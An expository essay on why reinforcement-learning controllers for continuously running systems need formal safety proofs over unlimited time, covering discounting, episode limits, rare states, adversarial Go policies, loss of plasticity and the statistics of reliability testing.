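# Why Formally Verified Safety Matters for Reinforcement Learning in Systems That Run Indefinitely

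## Learned policies, continuous operation and what it means to verify safety

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which are programs that measure a physical system and act on it to keep it in the desired state. Examples of controllers include a car's cruise control, the regulator of a distillation column and the software that cools a data centre. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement, using an algorithm to find or check the proof. Researchers apply it to learned controllers because these are usually neural networks with thousands of numerical weights, which nobody can judge by reading, and because some of the machines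 they might control run for years.

Industry has mostly relied on controllers with fixed settings. Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade-magazine article, attributes the interest in learned controllers to varying raw materials, aging equipment and the need to retune fixed controllers from time to time. It describes direct control by a learning system as rarely acceptable where safety is critical. Exceptions include a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan.

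### How a policy learns

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the car in front, is simple enough to describe in full. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) trained neural networks on a simplified version of it. Two cars travel along a straight line, the front one at a constant 28 metres per second. The *state* is everything needed to calculate what happens next: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The *observation* is the information the controller receives, here only the gap between the cars and its own car's speed. Ten times a second, the controller chooses one of two *actions*, either accelerating or decelerating at 1 metre per second squared. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments it was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

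The score is the *reward*. One version of the task gave a point for every step without a crash. Another also penalised the policy for straying from a target gap, so that a step earned 1 − 0.02(d − d*)², where d is the gap and d* the target. Training runs in *episodes*. In each one, the cars start afresh and the policy drives until it crashes or reaches a cap of 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at ten steps a second. A policy could train for up to 20 million steps, or about 23 days of driving, all in episodes of 100 seconds or less.

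The cars existed only in a *simulator*, a program that applies the model's equations step after step. Policies are usually trained this way because learning by trial and error means trying bad actions too. Electronic Design describes the normal industrial sequence as training in a digital twin (a simulator that engineers match to one particular plant), extensive validation, limited further learning on site, and continuous monitoring. A safety proof generally applies to a policy with fixed weights. Further learning produces a different policy, which needs its own proof.

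The learning algorithm maximises a weighted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about 0.25%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets discounting as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0.99, the expected run is 100 steps, or ten seconds, which is an unrealistic assumption for a machine meant to work for years.

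### The closed loop

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. Each action moves the plant, the plant produces the next observation, and that observation determines the next action. Policy and plant together form the *closed loop*. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because the same network might be harmless in a light car with good brakes and lethal in a loaded truck. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that a policy can withstand small input errors at every step and still end up in an unsafe state, because the errors compound.

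The best-known demonstration comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose once a second between flying on and turning left or right, weakly or strongly. The networks compressed a large table computed by dynamic programming rather than learning by trial and error, but they do the same job as a learned policy. They became a standard test case for verification tools, and most of that work proved statements about a single output, for instance that the system commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that only flies straight, the search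 usually needed less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. In one case the protected aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in.

Closed-loop reasoning also has to look several steps ahead. Suppose the following car is closing on the lead car at 10 metres per second and can brake at most at 1 metre per second squared. It needs ten seconds to match speeds and uses up 50 metres of the gap in that time. If the gap is 40 metres, nobody has crashed yet and no instrument shows an unsafe value, but no sequence of actions can prevent the collision because the mistake was made earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car already going too fast to brake in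 time to explain why blocking the last bad action is not enough.

For comparison, Bacci and colleagues tried analysing the network alone first and adding the plant afterwards. They computed the ranges of observations in which the network might choose each action, then put those ranges into the loop in place of the network. On every instance, this method ran out of time or gave no conclusion.

### What counts as safe

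The definition of safety used in verification predates this line of work. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) defined a safety property as one that "states that something will not happen". Its counterpart, a liveness property, requires that something eventually happens. The distinction arose from programs that run indefinitely. Earlier proof methods dealt with programs that finish and deliver a result, but few of the programs in question were supposed to finish, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

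A controller must never let the system enter an unsafe state. Let S be the safe set, the states the system is allowed to be in, and let X₀ be the set of states it may start in. The closed loop is safe if the state lies in S at every time t = 0, 1, 2, …, for every starting state in X₀ and every permitted sequence of disturbances (sensor noise, weather and anything else the policy does not choose). In the cruise-control example, S contains all states in which the gap is greater than zero.

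A safe policy can still perform badly. A car that always brakes never hits the car in front, so it is safe by this definition but useless. The published equations set no lower limit on its velocity, so the car would stop and then reverse faster and faster. It would still count as safe because the property forbids only a gap of zero or less. Much therefore depends on who defines the safe set and how carefully. It is also a mistake to treat a high reward as evidence of safety, because reward is averaged over runs and an excellent average can include a few crashes.

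### Formal verification and soundness

Lamport (1977) described a formal proof as one detailed and precise enough for a computer to check. To verify a closed loop, an engineer supplies the network's weights, the model of the plant, the limits on disturbances, the starting states and the safe set S. The algorithm then tries to show that no run allowed by these inputs leaves S. It cannot check runs one at a time, because there are infinitely many starting states even between a gap of 40 metres and a gap of 41, so it calculates with sets of states. It takes the current set of possible states, encloses all the states the loop could reach in one step in a slightly larger set with a simple shape, and repeats the process from that set.

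A method is *sound* if its answer "safe" is always true of the model. Kresse and colleagues explain that this requires the set computed at each step to include every trajectory the true system could take. Because the computed sets are larger than the true ones, they may include an unsafe state that no real run ever reaches, in which case the method fails to prove safety but hasn't shown any danger. Bacci and colleagues found this when they enclosed the reachable states of a cruise-control network in plain boxes, which grew until they included a gap of zero between the cars. They proved the same network safe by using shapes chosen to follow the distance between the cars. A method is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, safe or unsafe. No algorithm can be both sound and complete for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

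A proof also applies only to the system as modeled. In the cruise-control model, the lead car never brakes, so the theorem, though correct, does not guarantee safety when the lead car brakes.

### Tried runs, bounded runs and runs of any length

Before switching on a policy, an operator can ask whether it stayed safe in the runs that engineers tried, whether it stays safe in every possible run of up to T steps, or whether it stays safe in every possible run of any length.

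Testing shows only how a system behaves in the runs that are tried. It can easily miss failures, as Bak and Tran showed with a system they already knew was unsafe. They simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe runs on average. For aircraft that were also closing vertically, a hundred batches contained about seven unsafe runs in total, so more than nine in ten batches would have revealed no problem. One advantage of testing over any proof is that engineers can do it on the real plant.

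Finite-horizon verification checks every run of up to T steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the task in the form common to current tools, with a set of starting states, a time step of δ seconds, a number of steps T, and the requirement that the reachable states avoid the unsafe ones at each step from 0 to T. This is far stronger than testing because it covers all the starting states and all the permitted disturbances. But the guarantee ends after T × δ seconds, so a system proven safe for 1,000 steps could still crash at step 1,001.

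Increasing T helps less than one might hope. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle even for bounded proofs. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert* that the small excess in each enclosure carries into the next, so the sets grow until they are too large to prove anything. A proof for any finite T also leaves all later times unverified.

Infinite-horizon verification needs a different kind of argument, and *Vancomycert* contains a simple example. It concerns a neural network that chooses repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys in excess. (The network learned from examples of doses, not by reinforcement.) Sirman and colleagues prove that whenever the concentration in the blood is at or below the limit, the dose that the network picks cannot push it over the limit, even at its peak. The concentration is then still at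 or below the limit when the next dose is due, so the same proof covers any number of doses without following the treatment through time. The general form of this idea is the invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The safety property proved here is narrow, since a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy it. In 2021, Bacci and colleagues presented the first infinite-horizon verification method for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

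If a run has an end, a safety proof that covers the whole run is as good as one with no time limit. For example, a robot arm that makes a four-second movement and then returns to a checked starting position needs a proof for only four seconds.

### Systems that do not stop

Many systems run indefinitely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists traffic control, data-centre cooling and network management as examples. Another is Aurora, a learned program that decides how fast a computer should send data across a network. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) lists infinite runs among the features of such systems that verification has to handle. A power grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. A chemical plant may go a long time between planned shutdowns because stopping and restarting it is costly and hazardous.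 A satellite must keep its orientation from release to the end of its mission, with nobody there to return it to its starting position.

The lack of resets matters as much as the length of operation. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that in many real problems the designer does not control the environment and so cannot return it to an initial state. A policy that drifts into a difficult state during training is reset when the episode ends, but in service it has to continue from wherever its earlier actions have left the plant. It also has to run for much longer. A cruise controller that makes ten decisions a second would make about 315 million in a year of uninterrupted running, after training in episodes of at most 1,000.

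Not every such policy necessarily needs a proof over unlimited time. The proof takes effort, it may force engineers to simplify the model or accept a more cautious policy, and the plant may already have an emergency shutdown that limits the harm a bad policy can do. An operator whose policy has a good test record and a proof for the next hour can reasonably ask what a proof for all time would add. When would knowing whether a policy is safe for runs of any length change the decision to put it into service?

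## How a policy that trained well can fail in long service

A proof that covers runs of any length is useful because good results in training often, but not reliably, carry over to years of service. Training gives distant events almost no weight, stops scoring when the episode ends, and visits some states too rarely for the policy to learn about them. It also relies on a reward and a simulator that people wrote, and it can go wrong if it continues while the policy is controlling the plant. Researchers have measured these failures in simulated machines and a board game. Their experiments show how a learned controller can fail, but not how often industrial controllers do.

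### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 1,000 steps away (100 seconds in the cruise-control task) has about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) times the weight of a crash now. A higher factor delays this decline a little. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a paper on learning that never ends, plots the weights for five factors between 0.5 and 0.999, and all are close to zero by step 6,000, which is ten minutes at ten steps a second.

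A policy can still be safe when it gives a distant crash little weight, because it chooses again at every step. A crash that was 1,000 steps away is eventually only 50 steps away, where it counts 0.6 times as much as an immediate crash. If braking at that point still prevents the crash, a well-trained policy brakes. Discounting makes a policy unsafe when the last chance to act comes long before the disaster. Suppose pressure builds up slowly in a tank. Opening a valve reduces the reward by one point, and it helps only if the policy does it at least 2,000 steps before the tank would burst. A burst reduces the reward by a million points. From 2,000 steps away, the discounted penalty is 1,000,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.002 points, so the policy with the highest discounted reward never opens the valve. More training would not help, because leaving the valve shut is optimal under the objective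 the engineers set.

Discounting also favors delaying costs. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives a small example where a policy must eventually move from one state to another. Waiting has no cost, but moving does. Each step of waiting shrinks the discounted cost of the move, so any policy that moves can be improved by moving later, and no best policy exists. Maintenance that a controller can always postpone by one more step has the same structure.

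Engineers can try to avoid all this by stating the safety requirement separately from the reward. The standard way to do so is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step has a safety cost c as well as a reward, and the algorithm maximises reward subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over runs and d is a budget. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a budget suits quantities that add up, such as fuel or total exposure. It suits crashes badly. If a crash costs 1, a policy that is certain to crash at step 1,000 has an expected discounted cost of 0.00004 and easily meets a budget of 0.001. Removing the discount would not fully solve the problem either. As Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*,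 object, the constraint holds only on average, so violations become unlikely but remain possible.

Several papers from 2026 use the probability of staying safe instead of a budget. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) treats discounting as a run that stops at a random step, so its discounted safety value is the probability that no violation happens before the stop. Milosevic and colleagues build their constraint on the same kind of random stop, and write that it represents average survival "rather than hard pointwise safety". At γ = 0.99 the stop nearly always comes before step 1,000, so the policy that is certain to crash there has a safety value of about 0.99996 out of 1.

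Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow an undiscounted constraint that requires the state to remain in the safe set throughout a T-step run with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, although such a limit can imply it if the cost is suitably chosen. This probability constraint seems to me the right one for a task that ends after T steps.

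 For a machine that runs for years, T is finite all the same, and nothing constrains step T + 1.

A discount factor much closer to 1 would give the distant future enough weight. For an expected run of one year at ten steps a second, γ would have to be about 0.999999997, but learning becomes difficult long before γ gets that high. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which concerns the control of an experimental type of engine, explains that the further ahead the algorithm looks, the more actions could be responsible for each result. A controller that acts more often makes this worse because it needs more steps to cover the same period.

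### Episodes that end

Nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the score. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state task. In the first state, the policy can stay and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn one point. The second state is a trap that costs a point at every later step. If episodes have a fixed length, the best policy waits until the last step and then jumps. Much the same happened in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the observations included the time remaining, the policy learned to leap just before the 300-step limit. The leap gained some distance, and the fall would have come after scoring stopped.

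A policy without a clock cannot time a leap, but the time limit can distort its training in another way. Many algorithms judge an action by r + γv(s′), where r is the immediate reward and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. After a crash there is no more reward to come, so the algorithm rightly drops the second term. Pardo and colleagues say a common mistake is to drop it at the time limit too, as if no reward could follow. They kept the term when an episode ended only because time ran out. With this change, a policy trained in episodes of 200 steps kept the robot hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, so short episodes don't rule out long operation.

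The remedy relies on good estimates of v(s′), but slow drift can take the system into states for which there is no training data. Suppose a policy lets a reactor warm by 0.01 degrees a second. A 100-second episode ends one degree warmer, which may not reduce the reward. In service, the reactor would be 50 degrees warmer after about 83 minutes, a state that never occurred in training. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states, which helps if the engineers think to include hot ones.

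In later work, Bacci and colleagues trained policies to control a car's cruising speed, keep a ball bouncing, and balance a pole on a cart, all in episodes of at most 8,000 steps. They then tried to prove each policy safe for unlimited time. They succeeded with all 11 bouncing-ball policies, 20 of 22 cruise-control policies, and three or four of six pole-balancing policies, depending on the length of the time step. The others were not necessarily unsafe, but remained unproved after five minutes of computation. These results are encouraging for simple plants, although only five of the 22 cruise-control policies could be proved safe once the sensors had small errors.

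Longer training episodes may not help, as *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) found in a task where damage accumulates over a bricklayer's career. Policies were trained on the first 13, 20, 30 or all 49 years, then all ran for the full 49. The final result was 0.523 in all four groups, to within 0.001, and the levels of effort over the career were almost identical. The paper's explanation is that the first training update had already settled the behaviour, so even the policies trained on all 49 years learned nothing from the later ones.

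### States that training rarely visits

Training improves a policy mostly in the states it visits often. A state that comes up once in ten million steps barely affects the average reward, even if the policy does something disastrous there. The clearest measurements of this come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself.

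In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, and 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps of search, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

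The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until the attacker captures it. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games from December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the improved networks and tried two more defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

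| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research. Retraining also worked well against any attack that KataGo had already faced. But every defended program still had weaknesses that new attackers could find, usually in another variant of the ring. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of retraining at 512 search steps, though only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng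 and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself never faces an opponent that reasons differently.

A controller on a data network may face an opponent trying to make it fail, and so may any controller whose sensors an intruder can reach. Even without an attacker, as with a distillation column, years of changing weather, feed or traffic will produce combinations that training missed. The Go results don't measure how often that happens, but they show that a policy can be excellent on average and still fail in states that are easy to reach, and that fixing the known failures can leave many similar ones in place.

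Training can address many small input errors together instead of fixing failures one at a time. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass a set of possible inputs through the network at once and penalise the spread of the resulting actions. Verification tools could then prove the policies robust to input errors up to nine times larger than with standard training.

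### What the reward and the simulator leave out

Even perfect training only produces a policy that is good at earning the reward as written. One of the cruise-control rewards fell with the square of the distance from the target gap. With a target of 10 metres, gaps of 1 metre and 19 metres both earn −0.62, although at 100 kilometres an hour only the 1-metre gap is dangerous. A crash ends the episode with no separate penalty. At a gap of 40 metres the policy loses 17 points at every step, and crashing would stop the losses. The best policy closes to 10 metres and stays there, but a policy that has not yet learned to hold the gap scores better by hitting the car in front than by hanging back. For the pole-balancing task, Bacci and colleagues also tried a reward that could never be negative, which removes the incentive to end an episode early. They found no strong link, however, between the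 reward they used and whether a policy was safe.

Pardo and colleagues observed the opposite problem in Hopper. Without discounting, some policies stayed in place and collected the bonus for not falling over.

A hazard that the reward omits has no weight at any discount factor, and the training score doesn't show that it is missing. Designers can account for more hazards in training, but they have to think of each one. Milosevic and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles under limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of the feet on the ground. They caution that "failure" in their training objective is an event defined by the model, not a physical failure.

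The simulator can also be wrong. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained policies to walk a simulated ant-like robot and changed the floor's friction every two million steps. Performance dropped at each change, even with the better learning methods, and recovered only as the policy learned a new way of walking. A policy with fixed weights would not recover this way if the real floor were more slippery than the simulated one.

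Many policies still work when moved to real hardware. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from a simulator to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that the version they ran did not meet some assumptions of their safety theorems, so the theorems do not guarantee the good behaviour the robots showed in tests.

### Policies that keep learning

Dohare and colleagues found that standard learning methods can fail badly when they run for a long time. This is a problem if a policy keeps learning in service, which seems a natural way to handle a plant that differs from the simulator or changes with age. A network that has trained long enough may lose the ability to learn anything new, which they call *loss of plasticity*. They used PPO, a very common reinforcement learning algorithm that Bacci and colleagues also used to train their policies. When friction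 kept changing, PPO did well for the first two million steps and then got worse with each change.

Even when friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. A controller that acts ten times a second would reach these points after three and a half days and 23 days, so a policy could pass a careful trial on site and be useless within a month. Most units in the networks had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing.

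*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem in Rainbow, a different kind of algorithm from PPO, as it played a changing series of Atari games.

Dohare and colleagues proposed two main remedies. L2 regularisation continually pulls the weights towards zero, and *continual backpropagation* resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. Combining the two worked best. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise found that continuous measures work better than occasional ones.

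*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for PPO. PPO explores by adding random noise to its actions, and the size of this noise, σ, usually shrinks during training. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradient that drives learning grows at least in proportion to 1/σ as the noise vanishes, and the curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Halving the noise therefore roughly quadruples the curvature, and updates that were once safe begin to overshoot.

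Their experiments support this account. When they gave ordinary PPO the same noise levels as a run with L2 regularisation, it performed about as well. Shrinking the updates along with the noise prevented the collapse, but the robot then earned a reward of only about 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. With the noise switched off, the finished policy from continual backpropagation performed 20% worse than the one from L2 regularisation alone, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

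They then tested a fault that a real machine might develop. After training a policy for a robot arm in simulation, they locked one joint, continued the training, and ran the resulting policies on a real arm with 50 targets each. Policies whose noise they had reset to its original level averaged a score of 0.045, while the others averaged about −0.01.

This remedy has an obvious drawback on a running plant, because the noise consists of random actions. Operators can avoid it by retraining in a simulator, as Grieco and colleagues did, and then installing the new policy with fixed weights, but this reintroduces the simulator's errors.

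Mestres and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a policy stays close to meeting its safety constraint through K learning updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of error allowed for each update. If δ̄ is 0.0001, this lower bound falls to zero after 10,000 updates. Reducing δ̄ requires relatively few extra trial runs, since the number needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. Engineers can therefore choose a δ̄ small enough for any planned number of updates, but no fixed δ̄ can maintain the guarantee for a policy that never stops learning.

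## How small risks accumulate, and how much testing can show

A policy with fixed weights avoids the errors that accumulate over learning updates. But if it has even a small chance of failing at each step, the chance that it fails at least once grows over years of operation. Simple arithmetic shows how small the per-step chance must be to keep the total acceptably low. Finding out whether a particular policy meets that requirement is much harder, and for dangerous machines it usually takes more testing than anyone can do. Driving is a partial exception, because large fleets cover many miles quickly and human drivers, the standard of comparison, crash fairly often.

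### Risk per step and risk per year

Suppose that at every step a policy has the same probability p of failing, which here means letting the system enter an unsafe state. It gets through one step with probability 1 − p and through n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n steps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np),

which is close to np as long as np is small.

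Let p be one in a million. A controller that adjusts a slow chemical process every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so it has a 3.4% chance of failing within a year and a 50% chance within 20 years. A controller that acts every second makes 31.5 million decisions a year. It fails after 11.6 days on average and is almost certain to fail within a year. The cruise controller described earlier acts ten times a second, so it would need a p of about 3 in 100 billion to keep its yearly risk of failure at 1%.

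A network with fixed weights normally gives the same action whenever it receives the same observation, so the randomness in its failures comes from its inputs. As Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. Some policies are also random themselves, such as the networks Lechner and colleagues studied, which draw their weights from a probability distribution. With the usual bell-shaped distributions, such a network nearly always has a small chance of choosing an unsafe action. Lechner and colleagues therefore reject any weights outside a set that they have proved safe.

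The risk may also change over time. Let pₜ be the chance of failing at step t after surviving all the earlier steps. The chance of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is positive only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. This is because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than one half, so a policy that survives through that step has a more than even chance of never failing. The policy has a positive chance of getting that far unless failure is certain at one of the steps.

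For example, if pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches one half. If pₜ = 1/(t + 1), the risks also shrink towards zero, but the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), so failure is certain eventually. Any constant risk, however small, also makes eventual failure certain.

There is no obvious reason for a fixed policy to become safer at the required pace in a plant where the weather and feed keep changing in new ways, and wear on the plant may make it less safe. A proof over unlimited time avoids this problem by showing that every pₜ is zero, at least in the model. But no machine runs forever, and an operator can accept a constant risk if it is small enough. At a risk of one in ten billion per step, the chemical controller would have a 0.007% chance of failing in 20 years, which many operators would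 accept if they could be confident in the figure.

The number of copies matters as much as the length of service. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at about that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Lechner and colleagues similarly argue that a 99.9% guarantee of safety is not enough for millions of cars. With a million cars, it would allow about 1,000 to fail. Copies of one policy also share its faults, so a heatwave or a faulty map could make many of them fail on the same day.

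### What failure-free operation can show

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that a controller runs for N hours without failing is e^(−λN). The usual convention is to rule out any rate that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. By this *rule of three*, zero failures in N hours supports a failure rate of at most 3/N with 95% confidence. To support a given limit, the test must be long enough that a controller failing at that rate would fail about three times on average.

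IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates for functions that operate continuously. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below the upper limit of each range.

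| Safety integrity level | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours for the upper limit, at 95% confidence | The same in years at one plant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Showing that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aircraft figure, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing at 95% confidence. That is 340,000 years at one plant, or 34 years at 10,000 identical plants. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the hours by about half.

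Suppose a learned policy has run one plant for four years without a failure, the length of the record at the ENEOS plant. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate of at most 0.75 a year, or 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is nearly nine times the limit for the lowest band, which is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Nine identical plants with the same four-year record would provide just enough evidence to meet the limit. The policy's true failure rate may be far lower than 0.75 a year, but four years are too few to show it. Not every controller has to meet one of these bands, since a plant may rely on a separate shutdown system to prevent harm.

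Even these modest conclusions rest on strong assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood require a constant failure rate, detection of every failure, and future inputs that follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe a client with logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, apparently three times what level 3 requires. But the system's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, so everything it receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one long input, and the same sequence is unlikely to recur. In another case, software stopped working properly soon after assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developers had been sure it did not depend on satellite positioning.

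The software must also begin each run from a known state, or at least behave as if it did. This requirement is especially hard to meet in a plant whose condition depends on its past operation. If deposits slowly build up in a column, the hours of operation are not independent trials, and the fourth year may be riskier than the first. A thousand hours of operation in mild weather are also little evidence of how the plant will behave in a cold winter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a way to relax the assumption that test results are independent. In its driving example, consecutive failures mean that more testing is needed to restore confidence.

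It can still be useful to calculate what a record would show if all the assumptions held. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor argues that a claim is clearly overoptimistic if it fails even under the best possible conditions. The four-year record, for example, misses the lowest band even if nothing about the plant ever changes.

### Attempts to get by with less testing

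In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and they noted that cost rarely allows tests of more than ten copies.

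Engineers could try to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. With ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

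Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The rare ones left each take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it might do. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. Retraining a network changes many weights at once, so there seems to be even less reason to count its failure-free operation from before.

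Another shortcut is to test faster than real time, which helps if the system acts infrequently. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that acts ten times a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that acts once an hour needs only 32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought this would rarely help, because slower real-time systems usually take longer to process each input. A chemical process with a decision every 15 minutes could be an exception if its simulator is fast. The same formula gives 127 years on one computer, or less than seven weeks on 1,000 computers. However, these tests measure the failure rate only in the simulator, under the feed and weather that the engineers chose to simulate. For slow plants, the accuracy of the simulator is therefore a bigger problem than the amount of testing.

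Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for four years without failure therefore has an even chance of running for four more. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of a billion more.

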